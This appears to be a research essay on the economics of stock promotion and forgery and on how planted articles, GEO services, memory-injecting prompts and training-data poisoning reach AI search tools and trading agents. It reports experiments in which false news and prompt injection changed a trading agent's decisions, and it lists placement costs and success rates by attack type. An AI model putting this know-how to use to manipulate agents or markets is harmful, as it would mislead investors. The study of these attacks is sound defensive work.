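The false text was short and cost almost nothing to produce. Forgers put their effort into attaching a trusted name to it, but even that was often cheap. The forgery that caused the largest percentage fall was an email, while the SIM swap, which may have cost thousands of dollars, moved bitcoin by less than 3%. A forger can seldom use a trusted name twice. Craig's fake account had no effect the second time, and the SEC regained control of its account within an hour and a half.

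The changes in market value were far larger than the forgers' profits, but they overstate the harm because most shareholders did not trade during those minutes and lost nothing. Investors' actual losses from Craig's hoaxes were still, by one estimate, about 15,000 times what he made. The profits in the table may also be unusually low, because they come from people who got caught. A forger who traded more carefully might have made more without being caught.

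Profits were low partly because of timing. The paid articles about Galena went largely unchallenged for months, but an institution has good reason to deny a false story published in its name at once, and investors will believe the denial. Someone who wants to profit from the first price move has to sell short, or buy shares or options, before publishing, as Jakob and the Fitbit forgers did but Craig did not.

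Wang and Saxena note that the 2013 hoax needed one trusted account, whereas a trading agent can be misled by any text that reaches it. They regard their success rates as a lower bound because their attacker can only post, not take over the AP or Reuters. Human markets have also been misled by sources without that standing, including Craig's accounts and Hammer Capital. But the tariff claim spread through larger accounts and a television channel, and Craig's first hoax may have needed similar help. An agent that retrieves posts directly could react to the original post, especially since merely naming a source can persuade some agents.

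Wang and Saxena also argue that autonomy removes a human check, because a supervised trading desk had three minutes to question the AP tweet, while an agent acts at once. In the United and tariff cases, however, the people who were supposed to check the false news passed it on.

How often an agent trades also affects whether it acts on a hoax. Wang and Saxena's agent decides once per trading day, so it would have missed most ten-minute hoaxes. It could still have acted on one if its decision fell within those ten minutes, or if its news feed kept the false item and left out the denial. The United article shows how a feed could do this, because it stayed online for six years and a search engine then presented it as new.

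## What a promoter pays beyond the content

Mark Jakob's email about Emulex cost him nothing, but he also needed about $184,000 to buy shares, and he went to prison. Stock promoters have similar costs. A simple equation shows how the price of the content compares with the rest:

profit = N × (P − A) − C − I − p × F

N is the number of shares the promoter holds, P is the share price after the content has raised it but before the promoter sells, and A is what the promoter paid for each share. C is the total cost of placing the content. I is the money the promoter loses because selling pushes the price down, p is the probability of getting caught, and F is what the promoter pays if caught. The equation leaves out commissions and the cost of tying up capital, which matter less the sooner the promoter sells.

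In an invented example, a small company's shares trade at $0.50 and two promoters hold a million each. One bought them at the market price, and the other paid the company $0.05 a share. Each spends $20,000 on articles, which lift the price to $0.60. When they sell, price impact costs each of them an average of 5 cents a share, and each has a 10% chance of having to pay $400,000. In the last column of the table, the second promoter sells lawfully without any articles, and price impact averages 25 cents a share because few people are buying.

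| | Bought at $0.50, with articles | Received at $0.05, with articles | Received at $0.05, no articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price gain on a million shares | $100,000 | $550,000 | $450,000 |
| Placement cost | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | $0 |
| Price impact of selling | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | −$250,000 |
| Expected penalty | −$40,000 | −$40,000 | $0 |
| Profit | −$10,000 | $440,000 | $200,000 |

The same articles leave one promoter with a loss and the other with $440,000. The second promoter would have made $200,000 without them, so they added $240,000. They brought in $200,000 by attracting buyers and only $100,000 by raising the price, and they cost $60,000 in placement and expected penalty.

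The threat of a penalty also affects the two promoters differently. The first would make $30,000 without a penalty, so promotion is profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below 7.5%. For the second, it is profitable up to a chance of 70%. A court would probably demand more from the second promoter, who gained more, but even a penalty of $960,000, twice the profit before penalties, would lower that limit only to about 29%.

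### Cheap shares and insiders' sales

Lidingo was in a similar position to the second promoter. Galena paid it partly in options, which gave it the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The SEC found that Lidingo exercised options on five occasions between November 2013 and March 2014 and resold the shares within a week each time. Its money was tied up only for days, and if the stock had fallen, it could have let the options lapse. Galena knew that Lidingo made its income from the equity and could have restricted the shares to prevent a quick resale, but did not.

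Galena paid for the articles, not its chief executive, Mark Ahn. It gave Lidingo and DreamTeam $530,000 in cash, which ultimately came from its shareholders. On 27 January 2014, Ahn sold 796,765 of his shares. He later gave up $677,250 in gains in a settlement with the SEC, so the higher share price may have earned him more from that one sale than the whole promotion cost Galena in cash.

The $677,250 equals 85 cents times the number of shares he sold, rounded to the nearest dollar. The SEC did not explain the sum, but such an exact match suggests the agency estimated that the promotion raised the price by 85 cents a share. That would be a small part of the stock's rise from about $2 to over $7 during the campaign. This is the closest these cases come to an official estimate of how much paid articles moved a price, but a negotiated settlement is much weaker evidence than an event study.

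### Price impact

Albert Kyle, an economist, published the standard model of price impact in 1985. In his model, the dealers who set the price see only the total of buy and sell orders. They can't tell whether a seller knows that the stock is overpriced or just needs cash, so they lower the price a little for every share sold on balance. In the simplest version, with one round of trading, the change per share is

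λ = σᵥ ÷ 2σᵤ

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of the stock's value, which measures how uncertain that value is, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of uninformed traders' net orders, which measures their usual size.

Suppose σᵥ is 20 cents and σᵤ is 50,000 shares. Then λ is $0.000002, and selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by 20 cents. If publicity quadruples uninformed trading to 200,000 shares, the same sale lowers the price by only 5 cents. Content can therefore help a promoter even without raising the price, as it seems to have done in the German schemes.

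Kyle assumed that uninformed traders are as likely to sell as to buy and that dealers know how much of this trading to expect. During a promotion, most uninformed traders are buying, and dealers may not realise why, so a promoter could do better than the formula implies. In his model with many rounds of trading, the informed trader spreads orders out to hide them among everyone else's. Galena's insiders had months to do this, but James Craig's Twitter hoaxes gave him only minutes.

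### What promoters paid after getting caught

The settlements the SEC announced in April 2017 ranged from $2,200 to nearly $3 million, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Files Enforcement Actions Against Multiple Defendants In “Trolling-Type” Scheme* (2017). At the upper end, the former chief executive of ImmunoCellular had to pay $2.9 million, as Scrip's *Galena, ImmunoCellular Caught Up In US SEC Clampdown On Fraudulent Stock Promotions* reports.

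Three of the settlements give enough detail to estimate how strong a deterrent they were. The table includes Ahn's settlement, DreamTeam owner Michael McCarthy's (SEC, *In the Matter of Michael A. McCarthy*, 2017), and one from a related case (Securities Enforcement Empirical Database, *In the Matter of Ciaran Thornton*, 2017). The last column is the gain divided by the total bill, which is the chance of getting caught at which someone who expected those amounts would break even.

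| Person | Gain given up | Interest | Penalty | Total | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Ahn | $677,250 | $67,181 | $600,000 | $1,344,431 | 50% |
| Michael McCarthy | $42,000 | $3,906 | $75,000 | $120,906 | 35% |
| Ciaran Thornton | $9,600 | $859 | $20,000 | $30,459 | 32% |

Counting only money, then, Ahn could expect to profit if he thought the SEC was more likely than not to miss his scheme. The true break-even chances of being caught are higher if the defendants gained more than they had to give up, and lower if one counts lawyers' fees and lost careers. Ahn's settlement barred him from serving as a director or officer of a public company for five years. McCarthy agreed not to pay anyone for publicity about a client's stock during the same period unless the recipient promised in writing to disclose the payment. Neither settlement involved prison, unlike several of the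 cases over false announcements.

People caught in a stock promotion scheme may pay less than it brought in. In the Enzolytics case, the chief executive's daughter allegedly received at least $7.1 million from share sales. Morrison Foerster reports that she agreed to pay about $1.58 million in gains and interest plus a $136,000 penalty. The total is less than a quarter of what she allegedly received, though she did not admit the allegations and may not have kept all the money. Her father agreed to a $236,000 penalty.

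Sanctions also come late. The articles about Galena appeared between January 2012 and February 2014, and the SEC brought its charges three to five years later. Lidingo had started in 2011, so its earliest articles may have been nearly six years old by then, and the firm had dissolved in 2014. The delay cost Ahn little, because the interest he paid came to roughly 3% a year on the gain from his January 2014 sale.

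### How likely a promoter is to get caught

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September (SEC, 2026), down from 456 the year before and 784 in fiscal 2023 (Foley & Lardner, 2026). WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts civil penalties at $343 million in fiscal 2026, down from an adjusted $1.3 billion. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026* (2026) counts five new actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the first half of that year, the lowest first-half figure in at least 16 years.

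Few of these cases concern stock promotion. Foley & Lardner list 16 market manipulation actions in fiscal 2025, about 4% of the total. The SEC announced 14 such actions on a single day in April 2017. Some promotion frauds may instead be counted among the 90 actions over securities offerings.

SEC leaders reject case counts as a measure of success and say they are concentrating on fraud. In July 2026 the SEC (2026) formed a Retail Fraud Working Group to find fraud that harms ordinary investors, including pump-and-dumps. WilmerHale also expects the SEC's new AI office to notice unusual patterns sooner. It is too early to know whether the group or the office will catch more promoters. Fraud cases often take two years or more, so the 2026 figures mostly reflect earlier conduct. Someone who promotes a stock today should therefore care more about how active the SEC will be around 2030.

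The SEC can act faster by suspending trading, which it did 13 times in fiscal 2026 over suspected manipulation of Asia-based companies' shares. A suspension can leave a promoter with shares that are hard to sell, which may hurt more than a fine several years later.

None of these figures gives a detection rate. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, or about 118 for every action it filed. But several people may report the same fraud, many complaints concern something else, and most frauds may produce no complaint. The SEC also closed 1,095 matters that year after investigating possible violations (SEC, 2026), but that total doesn't show how many of the violations were real.

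In another kind of manipulation, fund managers and others trade aggressively at the end of the day to change a stock's closing price, which many contracts and fund valuations use. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, studied prosecuted cases on four American and Canadian exchanges. They estimate that about 1% of closing prices are manipulated, and that for each prosecuted instance another 308 to 326 go undetected or unprosecuted, which means only about 0.3% are prosecuted.

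They reached this figure by estimating who manipulates and who gets caught at the same time. In their simplified example, ten clever people and ten less clever people manipulate prices, and the authorities catch one of the first group and nine of the second. Someone who looked only at prosecutions would count ten manipulators and conclude that clever people rarely cheat. If manipulators are also unusually willing to take risks, and this doesn't affect whether they get caught, a researcher can measure the link between risk-taking and manipulation in the group that the authorities catch reliably, then use it to estimate how many in the other group escaped. The full model applies this logic in both directions at once. It needs at least one characteristic that affects manipulation but not detection, or the reverse, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate could be far off.

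In the invented example above, a 0.3% chance of getting caught would cut the expected penalty from $40,000 to about $1,250, and the first promoter would make nearly $29,000 instead of losing $10,000. But there are good reasons not to apply a rate for manipulated closing prices to stock promotion. Promotion leaves public text and angry investors behind, while a manipulated closing price may leave only a few odd trades. The rate is also per manipulated price, so someone who did it on a hundred independent occasions would have a better than one in four chance of getting caught at least once. Investigators who catch a trader or a promoter then search the records for other instances. Lidingo arranged more than 400 articles, so even if each had only a tiny chance of exposing the firm, the chance that at least one would do so could have been substantial.

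Comerton-Forde and Putniņš also found that larger regulatory budgets led to more prosecutions and less manipulation, so enforcement seems to deter some people. They warn that studies of prosecuted cases, including Aggarwal and Wu's, may be biased because regulators are more likely to notice large price moves. The same bias affects the profits and price changes in most of the court cases described so far. *Market manipulation* (2012), a survey, concluded that manipulation occurs in many kinds of markets but that much about it is poorly understood. The detection rate for paid promotion is still poorly understood.

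### Rumours and their limits

Penalties are not the only possible limit on manipulation. Readers might learn to ignore unreliable content, which would make it worthless to promoters.

*Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) builds on Kyle's model to explain why anyone would share a stock tip. In the model, an investor knows something about a company but has too little money to profit from it fully, so she buys what she can and spreads a vague rumour. Her followers buy too. Because they can't tell how good the news is, they sometimes push the price too high, and she can then profit a second time by selling. The rumours contain real information, and the followers also make money, at the expense of people who trade for other reasons.

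In *On the Profitability of Rumors*, Gelsomini (2024) adds people who spread rumours at random. Suppose a stock trades at $10 and is equally likely to be worth anything from $8 to $12, so good news raises its expected value by $1. The investor learns that the true value is $10.30, buys at $10 and spreads a favourable rumour. If 80% of such rumours come from informed people, the price rises to $10.80. She sells her shares for a gain of 80 cents each, then sells the same number short and gains another 50 cents on each as the price falls to $10.30. If only 20% of such rumours come from informed people, the price rises to just $10.20, below the true value of $10.30, so spreading the rumour gains her nothing.

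This suggests that cheap AI-written text could undermine promotion by filling websites with worthless tips, but only if readers knew how much of what they read was worthless and discounted it. Stock spam in the 2000s contained hardly any information, yet prices still rose on the days when the most spam was sent.

Gelsomini also finds that spreading rumours cannot be profitable when a stock is worth far more or far less than its price, which may be true of some penny stocks. Yet promoters have favoured penny stocks. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that the informed investor in his model always tells the truth about whether the news is good or bad, while a pump-and-dump promoter can praise a worthless company. Any rise in that company's price then overshoots its value.

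### Reputation and disposable names

*Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1989) shows why the risk of losing readers' trust is a weak limit on an author who lies about stocks, even one who keeps the same name. Honest experts make mistakes too, so a false prediction does not prove dishonesty. In the paper's model, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

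In the earlier example of their model, one false article cut the odds that the author was honest from 1:1 to 1:5. Each correct prediction multiplies those odds by 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so three in a row raise them above 1:1, and the author can then mislead readers again. If honest authors were never wrong, a single false prediction would expose a dishonest one.

If readers trust newcomers as much as they first trusted the old author, a promoter can restore the starting odds even faster by taking a new name. Losing a reputation can then never hurt the promoter much more than having to open another account.

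Readers can respond by trusting newcomers less. If they think only one new author in ten is honest, a negative article by a newcomer cuts the price in the earlier example from $0.50 to $0.46, not to $0.30. A newcomer then needs four correct predictions to reach even odds of being thought honest. But honest newcomers also lose influence. Readers in the 2010s do not seem to have been this sceptical, since Mitts found that the reversals came mainly after attacks by authors with no history or a clean one.

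Investors may believe a tip without knowing who started it. HEC Paris' *Why Investors Trade Unverified Rumors* describes a model of how this can happen. A small investor knows that a stock is worth more than its price but can't wait years for the market to notice. Telling others the truth makes the price adjust sooner, so the investor has an honest reason to share the information, and the people who hear it have a reason to believe it. A promoter can exploit that belief because a false rumour can look just like an honest one.

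Reputation limits promoters best when readers remember who was wrong and a new name is hard to establish. If a trading agent kept no record of authors' past predictions, a promoter would not even need to go to the small trouble of changing names.

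## How placed content reaches AI agents and what that costs

Human investors found promotions in their inboxes or on websites they chose to visit. An agent reads whatever its software fetches, so a promoter has to get an article past any editors and also get the software to fetch it. Researchers have measured how often planted articles appear in the answers of AI search tools, but they have much less evidence about agents that trade.

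### From publication to a decision

Suppose a promoter writes an article praising a small drug company, and someone's trading agent searches the web before deciding whether to buy the stock. For the agent to find the article, a website has to accept it and leave it up. A crawler, a program that copies web pages into a search engine's index, then has to find the page, which can take days.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI search tools read web pages to answer questions and cite some of those pages. The software rewrites the user's question as search queries, and a search engine returns candidate pages. A ranking program scores these pages for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes an answer from the highest-scoring passages. An agent that relies on such a tool receives only the answer unless it opens the cited pages.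 It then weighs the answer against market data and its owner's instructions. A spending limit or a request for the owner's approval can still stop a trade.

ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved, or about 110, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*. But it can still cite a page whose author has an obvious interest in the result. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain mentions a study of questions about the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

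An AI tool can also cite a page without the page affecting its answer. Liu and colleagues put distinctive phrases and figures in their planted articles so they could recognise them later. Once a tool started citing their articles about an invented product, 36% of its answers cited them, but only 5% repeated a distinctive claim.

A summary may sometimes help the promoter. A writer who discloses a payment at the bottom of an article has obeyed the touting rule, but a summary could easily leave the disclosure out. The agent would then read the praise without learning that someone had paid for it.

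### Feeds and training data

Some agents don't search but receive new items about each stock from sources their developer chose in advance, perhaps a news service and a list of accounts on X. Wang and Saxena assume that a trading agent's feed includes posts from X, Reddit, investor forums and press-release services. In their experiments, they put the false item directly into the text the agent reads, so their average success rate of 62% applies only to items that have already reached the agent.

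A promoter who gets content into one of the feed's sources may face little competition, because the feed might pass on every new item about a small company. The Emulex hoax reached many traders this way, through a news service that picked up the false press release.

Wang and Saxena cite a few attempts to test the earlier steps. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed web-scraping software, trading platforms and practitioners to argue that altered headlines could reach trading systems. Other researchers added articles written by a language model to a collection of crawled news, which changed the predictions of forecasting systems that retrieved from it. That experiment covers more of the path than most, but it stopped at the forecast and did not include a trade.

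An article may also end up in a model's training data. The promoter can't control when this happens, and the model's developer may filter the article out. Training data is a poor route for a pump-and-dump, which needs buyers in a particular week, but it might suit a company that wanted a lasting good reputation.

In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, 250 malicious documents were enough to teach fairly small models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites this research as showing that 250 such documents are enough to skew a model's outputs, but making a model favour a company in ordinary conversation is a different task and might take more.

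Some businesses have tried to influence an assistant's later answers by adding to its memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, many of them behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page. Each was an instruction to the user's assistant to remember something favourable about the company, and one named a financial blog as the source to use for cryptocurrency and finance. Free software made the prompts easy to produce.

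This is prompt injection, but it could help placed content if it made an assistant prefer the promoter's website in later searches. Microsoft did not report a success rate. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred on its own assistant, Copilot.

### How far the channels overlap

Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten American and Chinese AI search tools in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. Reddit was the most-cited website on Google's AI search and on Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT. Of each tool's ten most-cited websites, six to ten let ordinary users publish.

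The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites. At 15 of them, the barriers to both steps were low or medium, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or not at all. But some heavily cited sites were harder to post on. Reddit requires karma, which users earn through other people's votes, and its communities are strict about deleting posts. Yahoo accepts articles only from partner media. A promoter would face obstacles on both sites similar to those posed by Seeking Alpha's editors.

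The questions covered products, technical documentation, news and personal opinion, so we can learn little from them about how often the tools would cite Seeking Alpha or a press release in an answer about a small company's stock. We are still assuming that agents read several of the channels that stock promoters have used.

| Channel | Earlier use by promoters or forgers | How an agent could meet it | Evidence that agents read it |
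|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking Alpha | Paid articles, attacks on large companies | Web search or a news feed | Trading algorithms used it in the 2010s, but its use by LLM agents is unmeasured |
| Reddit | Stock promotion | Web search, a feed or a tracker of social media | The most-cited site on two of ten AI search tools, for questions not about stocks |
| X | Hoaxes, posts that add popular stocks' ticker symbols | A feed or a tracker of social media | Assumed by Wang and Saxena |
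| Press-release services | The Emulex hoax | A feed or web search | Assumed by Wang and Saxena |
| SEC filings | The false Fitbit offer | A data service or web search | Unmeasured |
| Email | Stock spam | Access to the owner's inbox | Unmeasured |

The tools also differ in which websites they cite most. On average, two of them shared only about six or seven of their 20 most-cited websites, judging by the overlap that Liu and colleagues report. American tools shared fewer than that with Chinese ones. Wang and Saxena warn that one post could move thousands of agents at once because they read the same feed. That is plausible for agents that use the same tool or data service, but a promoter who wanted to reach agents using several tools might have to publish on several sites.

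Some Chinese tools depend heavily on their owners' websites. Baidu's Wenxin took 20% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, and about a quarter from Baidu's sites altogether. Doubao took a similar share from the sites of its owner, ByteDance. A promoter could reach many of such a tool's sources through one company's platforms. But that company also controls the publishing rules and the search tool, so it could tighten both.

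### Agents with brokerage accounts

In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs use outside tools. The agents can place trades without the customer approving each one, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Launches Agentic Trading And AI Credit Card* adds that the company does not supervise or audit the agents and leaves customers responsible for monitoring their accounts. Nothing limits what the agents read, so customers' agents may draw on sources as different as a licensed news service and Reddit.

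In September, Robinhood announced agents inside its app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood (2026) said only that the agents were coming soon to eligible US customers. These agents can spend only the money in a separate account. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off. While approval is on, a promoter has to persuade the customer as well as the agent, although the customer may see little more than the agent's explanation.

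By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers, about 0.5% of the total, had opened accounts for their own agents. Robinhood says these agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes this as "transacting", but it would include looking up a price, and the number of trades is unknown. The amount of money in the accounts, which matters more to a promoter who needs buyers, is also unknown.

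By default, the built-in agents get market data and information about the customer's portfolio. Some optional data services use sources closer to the ones promoters use. One of them, ChatterFlow, costs $8 a month and tracks social media discussion of thousands of US stocks. If it gives agents only the amount or tone of that discussion, a single persuasive article would achieve very little, and a promoter would need many posts. If it also passes on the claims themselves, one widely repeated story might be enough.

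Like Interactive Brokers and Public.com, eToro and Coinbase let customers connect agents, according to Roberts. Legal responsibility for the trades is unsettled. Robinhood says that its agents don't give financial advice and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend.

### Tests with planted articles

Liu and colleagues ran the most careful tests of whether planted articles reach AI search tools. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on nine websites that the tools often cited. Each site carried one article on each of the same three topics: an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a subject that people had already written about. They then asked the ten tools about these topics every day for a week. Of 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained one of its distinctive claims.

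If the answers were spread evenly over the three topics, about 39% of those on the invented concept cited a planted article, compared with 9% for the invented product and 5% for the opinion. About 1% of the opinion answers repeated a distinctive claim. Competition from existing pages may not explain the whole gap between topics, because they also differed in other ways.

A second test used ten more invented topics, with three posts on each, and its results were similar to those for the invented concept. About 32% of 2,100 answers cited a post, and 29% repeated a distinctive claim. The posts on one topic had no effect.

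Stocks are real topics, but some get far more coverage than others. A large company has thousands of pages about it, so a new article about it probably faces conditions more like those of the opinion topic. A tiny company may have little beyond its filings and a few automatically generated price pages. Promoters already prefer tiny companies, and the lack of other coverage may give them another reason to, by making agents easier to reach.

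The choice of website mattered too. The researchers wrote matched pairs of articles about little-known places and put one article from each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before a tool cited one. No tool cited any of the 40 posts on a self-hosted blog within a week.

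Germain had more success with his own website, where in early 2026 he published a page about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and named himself champion. His article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that the trick took 20 minutes and that both ChatGPT and Google repeated the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this topic, which made it easy to dominate. His site may also have had a longer history than the researchers' blog. His success with a question that nobody else had answered is weak evidence that the trick would work for questions about a traded stock.

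Chinese state television staged a similar test for its consumer-rights programme in March 2026. An industry insider used commercial software to invent a wristband called the Apollo-9, with impossible features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". Caixin Global reports that the software produced more than ten false articles and that two AI models ranked the product highly within days. According to China Media Project (2026), one chatbot was recommending it within hours. The producers wanted a striking demonstration and probably would not have broadcast a failure, so the result doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

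The effect of planting articles on a much larger scale is disputed. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, produces millions of articles a year. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found false claims in only 5% of chatbot answers and references to the network in 8%. The researchers argued that chatbots cited the network mainly when few better sources covered the question.

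The two groups asked different questions. NewsGuard asked about particular falsehoods that the network had spread, and reliable sources may never have discussed some of them. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that planted articles have the most influence on topics that few other sources cover. Planted articles still shape the answer on those topics, and that may be enough for someone promoting an obscure stock.

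### Delay and deletion

The AI search tools that cited Liu and colleagues' articles took from about a day to more than five days to do so. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. These delays are short enough for a campaign like Galena's, which went on for months, but too long for a hoax as brief as the false AP tweet, unless the agent also has a faster feed.

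An article can continue to influence AI tools after it is removed. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after eleven days. Doubao still cited the invented concept during the next four days, and several other tools occasionally cited deleted articles. An agent could therefore act on a claim that a website or company had already withdrawn, much as traders acted on the old report about United's bankruptcy.

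### What placement costs

Businesses can pay for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which is any attempt to make AI tools retrieve, cite or name particular content. Much of it is ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, whose entry prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month in English-speaking markets and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China. Most offered to monitor AI answers and write content, and some also offered to publish it across many websites.

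The researchers paid one Chinese seller $14 to publicise an invented medical imaging method. Within 28 minutes of confirming the payment, the seller had delivered 13 public posts on five websites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented terms, which no AI tool had mentioned before the purchase.

This works out at about $1.08 a post, whereas DreamTeam paid $300 for an article on Seeking Alpha. Like Lidingo's best accounts, the seller's accounts had a posting history, but their earlier posts promoted unrelated products. The price was low because the websites review posts quickly and, presumably, because software rewrites the same text many times, so it is not a guide to the cost of getting past a financial website's editors. The figure also comes from a single purchase on a topic with no competing pages, and only one tool is known to have cited the posts.

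At that price, a promoter could afford many more posts, but each one would probably add less. Liu and colleagues compared six invented topics with between one and 20 articles each, all on the same site. The topic with one article got 24 citations and the topic with 20 got 128. Twenty times as many articles therefore brought only about five times as many citations, though differences between the topics could account for some of that. Twenty posts would still cost only about $22 at the seller's rate, so posting limits and the risk of detection might restrict a campaign more than money does.

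In *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么*, an investigation for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, 宋 and 王 (2026) report that less scrupulous sellers buy poor or false articles for between ten-odd and several tens of yuan each. They also report that a supplier may have bought a brand's place in an AI answer for 2,000 yuan. When they asked one seller how it could guarantee first place on Doubao, the seller talked about its important clients instead of answering.

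| Offer | Price | Promised result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 posts on five Chinese websites (Liu and colleagues) | $14 | Visibility in AI search | One tool cited one post within an hour |
| One low-quality article (宋 and 王) | Ten-odd to several tens of yuan, roughly $2 to $10 | None stated | Journalists' account |
| A brand's place in an AI answer (宋 and 王) | 2,000 yuan, about $290 | A mention in the answer | Journalists' account |
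| Three-month GEO subscription (China Media Project) | 3,600 to 32,800 yuan, about $520 to $4,765 | One provider guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform | Seller's claim |
| Campaign around a listed company's results (Caixin Global) | About 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 a month | 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI tool see the company's version | Seller's claim |

The service for listed companies most closely resembles stock promotion. A GEO executive told Caixin Global that companies, their publicity firms and GEO sellers now meet before earnings announcements. The sellers check how AI tools answer the questions investors are likely to ask, then write articles that support the company's preferred account and place them where the tools will find them. According to Caixin Global, clients use these services to bury bad news about themselves and spread damaging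 information about competitors. Liu and Moss found that suspected fake articles on Seeking Alpha also clustered just before earnings announcements.

The seller's promise to reach 80% to 90% of the investors who ask is far above anything in Liu and colleagues' overall results. Their highest figure for repeated claims was 66%, on Doubao, after it had begun citing articles about an invented concept that had no competition. A listed company has some advantages over those researchers, since AI tools are likely to cite its official statements anyway, and a seller could count any answer that agreed with them as a success. But no independent test has confirmed the seller's figure, and the seller has a reason to exaggerate.

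Three months of this service costs 50,000 yuan, or about $7,200, which is roughly an eighth of the $60,000 in cash that Galena paid Lidingo every three months. The comparison is rough because prices in China in 2026 may differ from American prices in 2013 for many reasons, and because the services differ. Lidingo supplied articles that investors could read, and its options gave it a stake in the share price. A GEO seller is paid for what AI tools tell people, whether or not anyone buys the stock.

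## What happens when trading agents read false news

False news often changes the decision of a trading agent that reads it. This happened in 62% of trials in the largest experiment, and in other experiments the share ranged from about a quarter of trials to all of them. The evidence is weaker for the tiny companies that stock promoters prefer, because the experiments mostly used large companies or Bitcoin.

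### The largest experiment

Wang and Saxena tested a simple agent, about 130 lines of code built around GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. For each stock, the agent receives recent prices, technical indicators (statistics traders calculate from past prices), its own cash and holdings, and some news. Its instructions are to follow the price trend. Wang and Saxena chose a cheap model because they expect ordinary investors to do the same. A stronger model costs more and takes longer to answer, and news quickly loses its value to a trader.

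The researchers wrote 25 false or slanted items and gave each one to the agent ten times for each of 15 US stocks, making 3,750 trials. They also ran 3,000 trials of prompt injection. They counted any change in the agent's action or the number of shares as a success.

| Kind of text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A single false fact, such as an arrest | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
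| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about the market's mood | 51% |
| All false or slanted news | 62% |
| Prompt injection | 14% |

In about 95% of the successes, the agent changed the action itself, not just the number of shares. The agent never changed its decision in 150 trials without added text, so random variation explains very little of the result.

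Prompt injection probably did worse than false news because it has to override the agent's instructions, which already tell the agent to use news. The comparison is slightly unfair because a quarter of the prompt-injection trials were attempts to misuse tools this agent didn't have. Excluding those trials raises the success rate of prompt injection to 16%.

Two false news items changed the trading decision in every trial on all 15 stocks. One reported a chief executive's arrest, and the other reported a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue. Both worked equally well whether or not they named the company. In a smaller test on three stocks, false news succeeded every time, even among 240 headlines about the wider market.

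The number of trials makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Wang and Saxena almost switched off the randomness in the model's answers, so ten repetitions of the same item for the same stock provide little more evidence than one. The result therefore rests on 375 combinations of item and stock, all on a single trading day, and another day could have given different results. For example, the agent would have left Amazon and Tesla alone on the day of the main test but bought both on the date of a later one. Even for the two items that never failed, Wang and Saxena calculate that the true success rate across similar stocks could be as low as 78%.

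### What the agent was already going to do

Without false news, the agent would have bought five of the stocks that day and done nothing about the other ten. Invented technical indicators changed 91% of its decisions about the ten but only 12% of those about the five. The example that Wang and Saxena print is favourable to the stock, which may explain the difference, because favourable text can't cause a purchase that the agent was already going to make. False facts changed every planned purchase and 69% of the other decisions.

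The agent's original plan also explains some of the variation between stocks, which ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. The ten stocks it would have left alone averaged 68%, and the five it would have bought averaged 48%. But Microsoft was one of the ten, so the plan doesn't explain its low figure.

A promoter with shares to sell gains only from agents that would not otherwise have bought, and these results suggest that favourable false news can lead many of them to buy. The effect also depends on the owner's settings. In a smaller test, Wang and Saxena told the agent to trade only when it was highly confident. False news then had no effect on the three stocks it would have left alone, but still changed 70% of decisions about the two it would have bought.

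False news changed the agent's decision 58% of the time when it owned nothing, but never when it already owned the stock. The second result doesn't show that owners are safe, because the agent was about to sell anyway, so bad news could have no visible effect.

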